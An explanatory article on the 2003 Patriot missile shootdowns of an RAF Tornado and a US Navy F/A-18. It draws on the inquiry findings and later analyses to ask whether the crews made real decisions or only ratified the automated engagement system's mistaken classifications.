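# The Patriot Missile Friendly-Fire Shootdowns of 2003 and Human Approval of Machine Engagement Decisions

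## How a Patriot battery went from radar track to launch in 2003

Patriot is a ground-based missile system that the US Army uses against aircraft and ballistic missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews shot down two aircraft from their own side, a kind of attack soldiers call fratricide. On 22 March a battery destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado and killed the two men aboard. On 2 April Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

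In both shootdowns, the Patriot software misclassified the aircraft as an incoming missile. It labelled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile, which homes on radar emissions and so threatens the Patriot radar. It labelled the F/A-18 a tactical ballistic missile, the short-range kind that Patriot batteries had been sent to the Gulf to stop. The operators had the means to overrule these labels, but none did. Whether they chose to fire or merely approved a decision the software had already made depends on what the computer did at each step, what the crew did, and what would have happened if the crew had done nothing.

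### The equipment and the people

The battery is the Patriot unit that fires. Its main parts, according to the U.S. Army's early field manual *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987), are a radar, a control station, a generator truck, a set of antenna masts and up to eight launchers. The radar antenna stays fixed on one sector of the sky and steers its beam electronically, and the same radar finds the target, follows it and guides the missile. The radar and launchers are unmanned, and the launchers may stand up to a kilometre from the radar. According to *Patriot Air Defense System*, a chapter of the Army's air defence handbook of October 2000, a launcher carries four of the older PAC-2 missiles, which burst close to the target, or sixteen of the newer PAC-3 missiles, which have to hit it.

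The three soldiers who operate a Patriot battery during an air battle all sit in the engagement control station, a shelter on the back of a truck. The tactical control officer and an enlisted assistant each have a display console, and the third soldier runs the communications equipment. The Army assigned one console operator to start and follow engagements and the other to make sure that the battery does not engage friendly aircraft. Any account of the 2003 shootdowns therefore has to explain why this assignment was not enough to prevent them.

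A battalion controls up to six batteries from its own truck-mounted shelter, the Information and Coordination Central, where a tactical director and an assistant sit at similar consoles. The shelter has no radar, so its computer assembles a picture from the batteries' reports and from data links to the brigade, to neighbouring battalions and, if need be, directly to the Air Force. The batteries could exchange data only in Patriot's internal format, so most of what a battery crew knew about the wider air battle came through the battalion. A battery without full links to its headquarters is in "autonomous" operation, which means that the crew is cut off, not that the machine acts alone. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance in Iraq and concluded that a battery there could be "very much alone", and that in some cases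 even its connection to the battalion was weak.

In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley, an Army Research Laboratory engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of Patriot and similar systems, describes how Army Patriot units work under the operational control of the Air Force, whose controlling authority grants permission to engage. At the start of the war, a crew could fire in self-defence without permission if it believed an anti-radiation missile was heading for its radar. The U.S. Army's *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations* (1997) sets out a doctrine of "management by exception", under which controllers stop prohibited engagements and let the others proceed. According to the same manual, units should expect tight central control whenever friendly air forces have air superiority, as they did over Iraq.

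The Defense Science Board records that Patriot's task in the invasion was to defend against tactical ballistic missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, though it could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles. Coalition pilots were therefore at little risk from Patriot unless the software mislabelled their aircraft as missiles.

### One track, step by step

Suppose a coalition jet flying home enters a battery's sector. The 1987 manual gives the fullest public account of what happens next. It deals with aircraft because the upgrades that let Patriot engage ballistic missiles began only in 1988, but the 2000 handbook outlines the same sequence.

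The radar picks up a jet, and the software opens a track, a running record of the object's position and speed. The battery's computer reports the track to the battalion, where another computer compares it with tracks from other units. If it matches one, the battery receives any information those units have about the object. The crew has little to do at this stage. An operator can drop a track or narrow the search, though the Army advised against narrowing it.

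**Classification.** The software then labels the track as an aircraft, an anti-radiation missile or a tactical ballistic missile. Hawley describes the question at this stage as "What is it?", followed by "Whose is it?". In his outline of the decision cycle, the radar and software supply the classification, and the humans add outside information and context. This division of labour is reasonable if the crew has such information, but a crew with a weak link to its battalion may have little beyond the console display, which includes the software's label.

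The software identifies an aircraft by keeping a score. The aircraft gains points for friendly behaviour, such as flying along an agreed safe-passage corridor, and loses them for behaviour that the unit has listed as hostile, such as jamming or popping up suddenly on the radar. Every few seconds the computer turns the total into an identity: friend, assumed friend, unknown or hostile. It has separate sets of point values for peacetime, heightened alert and war. Operators could assign identities by hand, but in 1987 the U.S. Army preferred the automatic setting, saying that it worked "more rapidly, reliably, and consistently" and would free the crew to watch the results and deal with special cases.

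An operator who disagrees with the computer can override its score by pressing a switch marked friend or hostile. Pressing "unknown" instead clears the existing identity and lets the software score the track again, so an operator who doubts a hostile label but is not sure the object is friendly may see the label return. When two units report different identities for the same object and the computers cannot resolve the conflict, an alert appears and the battalion's tactical director has to choose. This safeguard works only if a second unit is tracking the object and the data links are up.

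**Interrogation.** The strongest evidence that an aircraft is friendly comes from Identification Friend or Foe (IFF). The battery sends a coded radio question, and a transponder aboard a friendly aircraft sends back a coded reply. A valid reply in Mode 4, which is encrypted, immediately makes the track a "true friend", regardless of its score or what an operator has entered. Other modes, such as Modes 1 and 3, are unencrypted and provide weaker evidence because an enemy could imitate them. According to the 1987 manual, if a track labelled hostile answers in Mode 3, an officer may have to mark it as a friend by hand.

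A good IFF reply shows that an aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply does not show that it is hostile, since a transponder can fail or the codes on either side can be wrong. A missing reply is especially easy to misread when the track is labeled a missile. Missiles do not answer IFF, so a crew that sees "anti-radiation missile" on the screen and gets no reply has no new reason to doubt the label, and may well take the missing reply as confirmation.

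**Permission to fire.** Rules of engagement are orders that state when a unit may fire and on whose authority. Patriot's software applied them to aircraft through three settings. Higher headquarters chose the setting, which could differ from one block of airspace to another. The table shows which tracks the system could engage automatically under each setting.

| Identity of track | Weapons hold | Weapons tight | Weapons free |
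|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind of friend | No | No | No |
| Unknown | No | No | Yes |
| Hostile | No, but the crew may fire manually | Yes | Yes |

The system defaulted to weapons tight. To fire at a track marked as a friend, an operator first had to deliberately relabel it hostile. This safeguard did not protect friendly aircraft that the software had already marked as hostile.

The computer next works out which defended places the object could threaten and how long the crew has to launch. This "time to last launch" is the time the target needs to reach the defended place minus the Patriot missile's flight time. In a hypothetical case where the target would arrive in 50 seconds and the Patriot missile needs 20, the crew has 30 seconds to make any checks. At zero the crew must fire immediately, and below zero the target may get through before the missile reaches it. The computer puts the most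 urgent targets at the top of the to-be-engaged queue, a list shown on both consoles.

Once an operator or the software gives the order to engage, the rest of the launch is automatic. The computer loads guidance data into the missile, the launcher fires it, and the radar steers it towards the target. A PAC-3 missile switches on its own seeker as it gets close. The crew can still abort while the missile is in flight. The most drastic way in the 1987 manual was to stop the radar transmitting, which destroyed any missiles in the air and lost every track the battery held. A crew that thought an incoming missile was seconds away would be very reluctant to do that because of a doubt.

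### Automatic mode, semi-automatic mode and the launcher switch

Patriot's two engagement modes work in much the same way until targets are in the queue. In semi-automatic mode, the software recommends a target, and an operator must select it and press the ENGAGE button to launch a missile. If the battalion orders the shot, an alert appears on the battery's console, and the battery operator still has to press the button. In automatic mode, which the designers had adapted from an earlier anti-ballistic-missile system, the software fires at the targets in the queue unless an operator prevents it.

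If an operator is confused or busy with another track and does nothing, the missile stays on the launcher in semi-automatic mode but launches in automatic mode.

Outsiders' descriptions of Patriot seem to contradict each other. *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue (v.1)* (Watts and Bode, 2021) collects several of them. The manufacturer, Raytheon, advertised automated operation with a human override, while a Washington think tank called the system nearly autonomous, with only the final launch decision left to a person. The first description roughly fits Patriot's automatic mode, and the second its semi-automatic mode. Hawley regards semi-automatic Patriot as a modest step beyond Hawk, the Army's previous missile system of this class. He is much more critical of automatic mode, which he calls mostly all-or-none, because once it is on, an operator has few chances to influence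 how the software chooses and engages targets.

In 1997 the U.S. Army told its battalions to "fight in the automatic TBM engagement mode" against tactical ballistic missiles (TBMs), because operators had very little time to decide once the system had classified a target as one. This reasoning is sound for a real ballistic missile. In automatic mode, the classification both identifies the object and determines whether a person has to act before the battery fires at it.

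A launcher also has to be in "ready" status to fire on command; in "standby" it will not fire. Hawley recounts that after the Tornado shootdown, batteries dropped their launchers to standby while leaving the system in automatic mode, apparently because commanders wanted a second look before anything was launched. This meant that a person again had to act before a launch. But "Bring your launchers to ready" sounds like an order to prepare, and the person giving it had to remember that, with the system in automatic mode and a ballistic missile track already on the screen, it was in practice an order to fire.

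### Approving and deciding

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot is under what Hawley calls in-the-loop control, where people keep certain key functions and make all or most of the decisions. In automatic mode, it is under supervisory control (also called on-the-loop control), where the machine does the task while a person monitors it and intervenes when needed.

These terms describe where the person sits in the process, but not whether the person is judging anything. US policy has long required "positive human control" of such weapons, but Hawley complains that nobody has clearly defined it. In his experience, developers and users consider the requirement met even when it amounts to little more than "having a warm body at the system's control station".

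A substantive decision is a human choice that rests on the person's own assessment and would have been different if the facts had been different. Ratification is approving a machine's choice, or failing to veto it, without making a judgment that could have changed the outcome. One common cause of ratification is automation bias, the habit of relying on a machine's output more than its reliability warrants and so failing to check it. But even a wary operator with eight seconds and no outside information may be unable to do anything except ratify.

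Two operators in semi-automatic mode might each see a track that the software has labelled an anti-radiation missile. The first checks whether the track's speed and height fit such a missile, asks the battalion whether any friendly aircraft are due in that direction, hears that none are, and presses the button. This operator would have held fire if the battalion had said that a pair of jets was returning. The second reads the label and presses the button as drilled, and would have done so even if the battalion's screen had shown the jets. Only the first operator made a substantive decision, although the log would record the same keystroke for both.

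Whether an operator made a substantive decision doesn't depend on whether the shot was correct. The operator who checked with the battalion might have received a wrong answer and killed a friendly crew after deciding to fire, while the operator who didn't check might have destroyed a real missile without really deciding anything. An operator can also make a substantive decision in automatic mode, without touching a switch, by watching the engagement closely, finding good reason to believe the system's label and letting the missile launch.

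## The Tornado shootdown of 22 March 2003: what the inquiries found

The shootdown killed the crew of Tornado ZG710, Flight Lieutenant Kevin Main, the pilot, and Flight Lieutenant David Williams, the navigator (UK Ministry of Defence, *Operations in Iraq*, 2003). An RAF Board of Inquiry and the US Army ran separate investigations and shared information. The RAF Board had the aircraft's data recorder, its wreckage, and witness statements from British and American personnel. The public account of its findings is a six-page Ministry of Defence summary, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004).

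### The last minutes of ZG710

ZG710 was the second of two Tornados flying back to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. It was 2.48 am on 23 March in Kuwait but still 22 March in Greenwich Mean Time, so accounts give both dates. Ground crew had checked the aircraft's IFF before engine start and found it working. When they returned to Kuwaiti airspace, the two men did their own checks and noted that the IFF switches were in the right positions. Main then began to descend, from about 23,000 feet according to The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004).

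The crew of a US Army Patriot battery were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their system began to track the Tornado. Their display showed the track as an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them. The battery queried the track by IFF and got no reply. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, adds that the battery queried the track again before firing a single missile. The missile hit the Tornado at 17,938 feet. Main and Williams died instantly, and neither had started to eject.

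The RAF Board listed eight contributory factors, five of which concerned Patriot. Caplin (2004), the junior defence minister who reported the findings to Parliament, said that "no single cause was to blame".

### How a descending jet came to look like a missile

Patriot's software recognises hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics. The criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available around the world, and the Tornado met them as it began descending towards Ali Al Salem. The RAF Board considered that the criteria should have been much narrower and fitted to the known threat from Iraq. The Times reported that Iraq fired no anti-radiation missiles at coalition ground systems during the war, although nobody in the battery could have known that on the third day of the air campaign.

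The software's criteria included the lack of an IFF reply, so the Tornado's failure to reply had helped produce the label. When the crew saw that the track had not replied, they were looking at evidence the software had already used.

Somebody could have narrowed the criteria before the war. McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), argues that the battalion could have sent tighter criteria by voice and that the crew could have typed them in. Doing so would have required people who understood these settings. The US Army's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), an information paper written after the invasion, describes general knowledge of Patriot's start-up data and of how that data shaped the air battle as "minimal". The paper does not single out the anti-radiation missile criteria,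 but such limited knowledge makes it less surprising that nobody changed them.

The rules of engagement then allowed the crew to fire in self-defence because the system had wrongly classified the Tornado as a missile. The RAF Board found that the rules were not robust enough to stop a friendly aircraft from being misclassified and then attacked on that basis. The rules did not govern classification, but they were weak because they required no evidence of a missile beyond what the software had already used to classify the aircraft as one.

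### Why the crew did not correct the label

The RAF Board found that Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The crew that shot down the Tornado had practised recognising generic threats, without concentrating on the missiles Iraq might use or on spotting false alarms.

The Board described the Patriot crew as fully trained, Flight International (2004) called them "newly trained", and The Times called them inexperienced. All three descriptions could be true, since a soldier can finish the required course and still have little practice. The US Army's own board of inquiry thought the course itself was inadequate. Its reports are classified, but Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, quotes its criticism that training emphasised "rote drills versus the exercise of high-level judgment".

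The RAF Board concluded that if the crew had held fire, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The software had labelled it a missile because of how it was moving at that moment. A jet on its way to land turns, slows and levels off, so it would eventually stop looking like a missile diving at a radar. Waiting was therefore a way to check the label without extra equipment. But a crew who believed the label would have thought that waiting gave an incoming missile more time to reach them, and they had learned not to wait.

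The battery also lacked its communications suite, which was still on its way from the United States. The crew reached their battalion by radio through a neighbouring battery that had voice and data links, but they could not see the wider air picture on their own screens. The RAF Board considered that a crew with that picture would have been more likely to recognise ZG710 as a friendly aircraft whose IFF was not working. According to The Cove, the other Tornado's IFF was working, so a crew who knew that the jets were returning as a pair would have had a good clue that ZG710 was friendly. The US Army's information paper lists long-haul communications equipment as a major shortfall across its Patriot brigades.

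The battery also had not loaded the codes for Mode 1 IFF, which all coalition aircraft used in Iraq. Its equipment for the encrypted Mode 4 worked throughout. The RAF Board thought that poor links to the battalion might have made the Mode 1 codes harder to obtain, and that the lack of codes made the accident more likely.

The Mode 1 codes might not have helped much. The Board concluded that a power supply failure was the most likely reason the Tornado did not respond to IFF queries, and it found no firm evidence that the aircraft had responded to any during the entire mission. The codes would have helped only if the fault affected Mode 4 alone, because a failure of the whole transponder would also have prevented it from answering Mode 1 queries.

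### The silent transponder and the route home

The aircrew did not know about the fault. Some power failures in the Tornado's IFF did not trigger a cockpit warning. The RAF Board ruled out the possibility that Williams had switched the system off, by accident or on purpose.

Two earlier checks had not revealed a problem. The ground crew tested only Mode 4, before the engines started. An RAF Regiment unit with Rapier air defence missiles regularly checked the IFF of departing aircraft and did not report ZG710 or log a fault. But McCarthy points out that the unit may have failed to query the aircraft, or to notice that no reply came back.

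The RAF Board found that ZG710 had followed the published speeds and heights for a return to Ali Al Salem. The fault lay in the procedures, which did not account for the positions of the Patriot batteries or the likely arcs of their missiles. Had they done so, the Tornado might have taken a different route. A separate procedure covered aircraft whose IFF had failed, but it was useless to a crew who thought theirs was working. The Board also found the instructions on flying without IFF misleading. Early press reports had put some of the blame on the aircrew's route. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) relayed a claim that the Tornado had missed the zone set aside for friendly aircraft entering Kuwait.

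The Board made 12 recommendations, of which the Ministry of Defence summary gives five. They include research into how the Tornado's IFF could fail and closer coordination between those who planned the use of airspace and those who ran operations. The head of RAF Strike Command added three more: a live IFF check with a controlling authority after every take-off, a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure, and a review of how air and land headquarters coordinated airspace. None of the published recommendations calls directly for a change to Patriot. On the American side, the Board asked only that the investigators receive its full report and that British liaison officers follow up what the Americans did in response to their own report.

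### One minute or ten seconds

According to the RAF Board, the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to engage. Hawley puts the decision time at "less than 10 seconds". The Cove gives three minutes as the time between the software's classification of the Tornado and its destruction.

The three-minute figure is easy to reconcile with the Board's one minute, because it includes the missile's flight and any time before the crew turned to the decision. The ten-second figure is harder to reconcile. Hawley mentions it in passing, while noting how little time crews have against ballistic missiles, and does not explain how it was measured. But his team had read documents from the boards of inquiry, so the figure may well rest on evidence that is not public. It could be the time the crew took, or the time left after a late prompt from the software.

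The Times report seems to support the Board, but its figures are too doubtful to confirm the Board's account. It put the Tornado 16 miles from the battery, "one minute's flying time", when the missile hit. An aircraft would have to fly at 960 miles an hour to cover that distance in a minute, which is well above the speed of sound and implausible for a jet following a landing procedure.

The Board's figure of one minute is the better evidence of how long the crew had, because the Board was investigating this particular event and had the aircraft's recorder and the witness statements. How much of that minute the crew used is unknown. Even a full minute may not have been enough to get help, because McCarthy judged that the crew were unlikely to reach someone at the battalion over the slow radio relay in time to learn that the track was harmless. They could have watched the track for a while,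 which they could hardly have done in ten seconds.

### Whether the crew fired or failed to stop the system

According to the RAF Board's summary, the crew "launched the missile", and the Tornado might have survived if they had "delayed firing", which implies that the battery was probably in semi-automatic mode. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) describes something closer to a failure to intervene. In that account, Patriot operators worked by management by exception and had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution, which implies that the battery was in automatic mode.

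Two sources give Cummings some indirect support, though neither shows which mode the battery that shot down the Tornado was in. According to Hawley, the batteries that put their launchers on standby after the shootdown were in automatic mode, which suggests that this mode was already common. An Army lessons-learned briefing that Government Executive obtained in July 2003 recommended that crews run their systems manually instead of leaving them on automatic.

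Cummings cites a 2003 document from the Army command in charge of Patriot units, but she covers both shootdowns in a single sentence, and her account of the veto may refer to the F/A-18 case or to Patriot operations in general. The RAF Board, by contrast, was writing about one launch. US Central Command, the American headquarters responsible for the war, also concluded that the crew "fired". It is therefore more likely than not that an operator authorised the shot. Some doubt remains, because an investigator might write that a crew "launched" a missile even if the crew had let an automatic launch go ahead, and neither public finding states the operating mode or mentions anyone pressing a button.

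### Was it an IFF failure?

Central Command announced its conclusions on 14 May 2004, the day the British summary appeared. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that Central Command's investigators found the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. They found no negligence, and nobody faced charges or discipline. Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failure of the Tornado's transponder.

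The RAF Board concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the classification and the engagement. No other single change would have protected the aircraft as reliably, because a valid Mode 4 reply overrides any other label.

But the same reasoning points to other causes. If its criteria had fitted only the missiles Iraq was known to have, the software might never have labelled the Tornado a missile, and it would probably have dropped the label if the crew had waited. Transponders sometimes fail, and the Defense Science Board later found that poor Mode 4 performance was a wider problem. This failure was fatal because the crew had almost no other way to discover the error. They had no Mode 1 codes and no air picture from the battalion, and nobody had taught them what a false alarm looked like. They could only watch and wait, which their training discouraged.

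Central Command's explanation accounts for the wrong label, but not for why a wrong label was enough to get two men killed. The British findings are more useful on that question.

### McCarthy's reanalysis

McCarthy re-examined the case in 2013 using a method devised by his MIT supervisor, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. Her model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a problem of control, whereas many accident investigations look for a chain of failures, each causing the next. In STAMP, every controller, whether a person or a computer, needs a goal, a way to act, feedback and a "process model", which is a working picture of what it controls. Accidents tend to happen when the process model stops matching reality.

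Applying the model to a past accident takes nine steps. The analyst defines the hazards and the safety constraints that should have contained them, then identifies who was supposed to enforce each constraint. He starts with the equipment and works up the chain of command, asking at each level why the controls failed and why people's actions made sense to them at the time. In the later steps, he examines communication between levels and how risk built up over time, and finally makes recommendations.

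| Level | Main control flaws McCarthy found | Mistaken belief he attributed to people there |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot battery | No Mode 1 codes or data link; missile criteria too broad | This was a missile, and Mode 4 would identify any friend |
| Tornado crew | No warning of the IFF fault | The IFF was working |
| Patriot battalion | Let the battery rely on one means of identification; gave no order to narrow the criteria | Possibly that IFF would be enough without a data link |
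| RAF air wing | Tested only Mode 4, and only on the ground | The ground check was enough, and the cockpit would show any later fault |
| Land and air commands | Did not coordinate friendly flights with missile batteries | None given |
| Combined headquarters | Incomplete policy on IFF checks and on aircraft flying near batteries | A check on the ground was enough |

Every mistaken belief McCarthy names involves trust in the same transponder. The headquarters and crews all relied on that one device, and nobody was in a position to notice that it had stopped working, so there were fewer separate layers of protection than there appeared to be.

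Some of his recommendations repeat those of the RAF, but others go further. He wanted the Army to reconsider whether a battery should operate without data links where friendly aircraft greatly outnumber threats. He wanted crews to learn to classify a track from its flight characteristics, independently of the software, so that they could override its mistakes. He also noticed a flaw in the ground test of IFF. Staff who check a transponder against the codes they have just loaded will confirm that it works even if the codes are wrong, so he recommended that an independent source do the checking. He also called for an investigation into why no unit had reported ZG710's silence at any point in its mission.

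McCarthy had no new evidence and worked from the public British summary and the Defense Science Board's report. Some of his details go beyond those sources or are hard to reconcile with other accounts. For example, he places the battery near Camp Doha, while The Times put it on the Iraqi border. His analysis is strongest in identifying missing safeguards. The beliefs in the right-hand column are mostly inferences from what people did, and he says only that the battalion's belief was "possible".

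### What the crew was thinking

The RAF Board had good evidence of what the aircraft was doing, which codes the battery held and whether a reply came back. Witness statements can reveal more about what an operator was thinking, but people give them after they know the outcome. Anyone in the Patriot crew who made a statement would have had good reason to emphasise how much the track had looked like a missile. The published summary doesn't quote any such statements.

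The finding that the crew followed the rules also doesn't show that the operator made a substantive decision, because the rules allowed an operator to spend most of the minute studying the track or to fire as soon as the symbol appeared. The RAF Board's view that a fuller air picture would have helped implies that the operators would have acted on contrary evidence. But this is only an estimate of what they would have done, since they received no such evidence.

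Later writers have sometimes been more confident than the inquiries about the role of automation bias. The academic paper *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* counts both Patriot shootdowns among its harms. That is a reasonable suspicion about a crew who had learned to trust the system, but a sceptical operator who saw the same symbol, with no IFF reply and no useful link to the battalion, might also have fired.

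In *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams*, Hawley and Mares (2007) praise the boards of inquiry for piecing together the "technical and operational circumstances" of the shootdowns. In 2004, a separate Army Research Laboratory study examined human performance. Its staff read the boards' documents, interviewed knowledgeable people around Fort Bliss, the Army's air defence base in Texas, and watched Patriot crews train. The general who commissioned the study wanted to know how the Patriot force had reached the point where the incidents could happen, and did not want the incidents themselves dissected again. The study is therefore better evidence about the habits of Patriot crews in general than about what these operators were thinking before the launch.

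## The F/A-18 shootdown of 2 April 2003: what the inquiries found

After the Tornado was shot down, a British group captain told his aircrews that the Americans had made "a rapid and prudent re-evaluation" of Patriot's rules of engagement and that there was "no danger of inadvertent engagement". UPI quoted him in late April 2003, after Patriot missiles had killed a US Navy pilot.

One of the precautions taken after the Tornado shootdown helped cause the second shootdown. The standby arrangement that Hawley describes seemed to give commanders their second look without giving up automatic mode. The computer kept classifying tracks and queuing targets at its own speed, but no missile could be fired until somebody returned a launcher to ready.

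### The F-16 that fired on a Patriot radar

Two days after the Tornado shootdown, on Monday 24 March, a Patriot battery about 30 miles south of Najaf locked its radar on to a US Air Force F-16, and the pilot fired an anti-radiation missile at it, according to the Associated Press' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery* (2003). The missile damaged the radar but hurt nobody. CBS News' *Patriot Eyed In Downing Of Navy Jet* gives the date as 25 March, the day Central Command announced the incident. A Central Command spokesman said that everyone involved had "executed according to their training".

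The Air Force maintained that the pilot had not known the radar was American. But an article on the website Trench Art quotes another F-16 pilot who was glad that the Army had one fewer radar to point at him. It also quotes the historian Benjamin Lambeth, who found that many allied pilots considered Patriot a greater danger than any Iraqi surface-to-air missile.

UPI relayed a Washington Post report that the battery's crew had taken cover from artillery and left the system in automatic mode. If so, nobody was at the consoles to check what the radar had locked on to.

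### The loss of Lieutenant White

Lieutenant Nathan White, aged 30, flew F/A-18s from the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk. In his last e-mail home, he described the "airborne highways" that kept jets clear of each other and of the Army's Patriot batteries. Just after midnight on 2 April he was near Karbala, returning from a bombing raid alongside his squadron commander. Patriot batteries were protecting the Army's 3rd Infantry Division as it drove north towards Baghdad. Riggs (2004), in *Blue On Blue*, reported that intelligence briefings had warned one Patriot battalion to expect heavy attacks there by missiles with chemical warheads. Riggs, a Dallas television reporter, had been embedded with that battalion but left before the shootdown, so his account of the night relies on unnamed Army sources.

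Central Command published a summary of its investigation on 10 December 2004. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that a Patriot battery mistook White's jet for an Iraqi missile and notified the battalion's command centre, which marked the jet's path as a missile track. Seconds later another battery, closer to the front, also reported a missile and concluded that the missile was heading for it and the troops it was defending. The command centre then gave an order, and two missiles left the launchers.

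White radioed that he could see the launches, which appeared as white flashes in his night-vision equipment. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, he tried to evade the missiles, but they destroyed his aircraft in less than ten seconds. UPI reports that he died six seconds after his radio call. Both missiles were PAC-3s, according to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005). Riggs's sources told him that the forward battery's crew were euphoric because their screens showed they had destroyed a ballistic missile.

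### Why the second report added so little

According to Central Command, the matching reports made the operators "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile". Trusting a second report is usually reasonable, but it is strong evidence only if it would probably have been different had the first one been wrong.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that 2 in every 100 suspicious tracks are real missiles, and that a battery reports a missile 95 per cent of the time when there is one and 5 per cent of the time when there isn't. After one report, the chance of a real missile is about 28 per cent. If a second battery also reports a missile, and its errors are unrelated to those of the first, the chance rises to 88 per cent. But if whatever fools one battery also fools the other nine times out of ten, the chance rises only to 29 per cent.

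The batteries near Karbala used the same kind of radar and the same software to label what it detected. The command centre had no radar, so when it marked the track as a missile it was repeating the rear battery's report. The forward battery, which Riggs identifies as Echo Battery, may not have assessed the track independently either. His sources said the symbol on its screen indicated that several Patriot batteries were tracking the missile.

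Echo's crew had some reason to be wary of false tracks, because their battalion had been seeing them since before the invasion. But this one came with a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact on Echo's own position, and Riggs's sources said it did not resemble any false track the soldiers had seen. The apparent agreement between batteries may therefore have overcome doubts the crew would otherwise have had. They also had little chance to learn from other units' mistakes because, according to the US Army's information paper of September 2003, Patriot sites across the region did not share information about anomalies.

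Riggs's sources also mentioned "further corroboration" of a launch, but he does not say what it was. If it came from outside the Patriot network, the operators had better grounds for their confidence than Central Command's account suggests. A report from an Air Force radar plane, for example, would have been much more independent than one from another Patriot battery.

The U.S. Army has acknowledged in general terms that its computers needed to match tracks better. Its December 2004 *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* listed better "correlation of airborne objects" among the software changes since the war.

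### How an order to prepare launched the missiles

Hawley explains how the standby arrangement failed. The battalion's tactical director saw the missile track and ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready". The director meant only to prepare for an engagement, but the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the director either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. A target was already in the system, so the first available launcher fired.

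What the order did depended on the mode:

| Launcher status | Semi-automatic mode | Automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
| Standby | Cannot fire | Cannot fire |
| Ready | Fires only if an operator authorises it | Fires unless an operator stops it |

In semi-automatic mode, the director's order would have done only what the director intended. Commanders had restored a human step before each launch by putting the launchers on standby, but had moved that step from the ENGAGE button to a control normally used for preparation.

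The new step was also much less specific than the old one. An operator who presses ENGAGE has selected a particular target, whereas a ready launcher is available for any target the software selects. The arrangement was weakest when a missile track appeared, because that is when a commander would want the launchers ready. A director who waited for the second look before readying them would lose time if the missile was real, but readying them during that look would start the engagement.

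The battalion may have had a way round this. UPI, drawing on Army documents, describes an "engage hold" command that blocked automatic launches against a chosen target. If the command worked on ballistic missile tracks, the battalion could have used it on the doubtful track before bringing up the launchers. None of the accounts mentions anyone trying this.

The launch was probably unintended, although The Washington Post reports that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. The Post's wording is probably a loose paraphrase. NBC News quotes Central Command's summary as saying that the command centre ordered the battery "to launch status" and the missiles were then launched, which is much closer to Hawley's version. Ten months before the summary came out, Riggs had also reported that an officer told Echo to bring its launchers up to "operate", which started a sequence leading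 to an automated launch.

Central Command added that "proper procedures for obtaining launch status were violated", but did not say which ones. This could mean that the battalion needed permission from a higher command before it raised the launchers. If so, somebody had recognised that readying a launcher was close to authorising a shot, and the director's misunderstanding would be harder to excuse.

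Later summaries describe these events as the more familiar case of a person approving a machine's recommendation. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 445*, for instance, describes the misidentification as "prompting an operator to fire two missiles". In Hawley's account, however, nobody made a substantive decision to fire. The director gave an order that had the effect of an approval, but did not know there was anything to approve.

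However, the director did believe the track was a missile and might have ordered a launch a few seconds later anyway. The early launch mattered because it cut short the time for checking, and the missiles left before anyone had looked at the additional data on the track. Riggs reports that an operator could call up this data by pressing a tab, and that it included whether the track was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft.

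### A misread jet or a missile that never existed

According to Central Command's summary, the operators detected White's jet and mistook it for a missile. Hawley wrote in 2007 that the system had misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, which seems to be the same explanation. But in 2017 he said that the track was false, caused by electromagnetic interference between radars, and that there was no object where the system reported a missile. The PAC-3's own seeker, searching for a ballistic missile, found White's jet.

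In *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, Theodore Postol, an MIT physicist and long-standing critic of Patriot, had worked out how such a track could arise. A radar measures distance by timing the echo of its own pulse. If two similar radars in the same operating mode illuminate the same jet, a pulse from one can bounce off the jet and reach the other, which processes it as a late echo of its own pulse and registers a second object farther away than the jet.

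In Postol's example, the stray pulse arrives a tenth of a millisecond late. Radio waves travel 30 kilometres in that time. Since a radar halves the total distance to allow for the trip out and back, the "ghost" appears about 15 kilometres beyond the jet. At certain aircraft heights and distances between radars, the ghost's apparent altitude, speed and rate of descent closely match those of a short-range ballistic missile, even though the jet is subsonic.

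A ghost would explain how operators could confuse a plane with a much faster missile, an explanation The Washington Post found missing from the official summary. It would also fit Postol's statement to MIT Technology Review that two of the interceptors fired at friendly aircraft made large course corrections to reach them. Because a ghost lies on the same line of sight as the jet that produces it, an interceptor heading for the ghost could well pass near the jet. White would then have been in more danger than Hawley's phrase "in the wrong place at the wrong time" suggests.

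Postol called this explanation a guess, and his diagrams show how one radar might detect a ghost but not why another would report a matching one. Both kinds of error also occurred in the field. In *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* (2004), a report on a "60 Minutes" investigation, Riggs recalled that some of the ballistic missiles on Patriot screens did not exist and others were friendly American aircraft. Hawley's later account is still more likely, because it explains both the missile-like track and the collision with the jet, and his team had read documents from the boards of inquiry.

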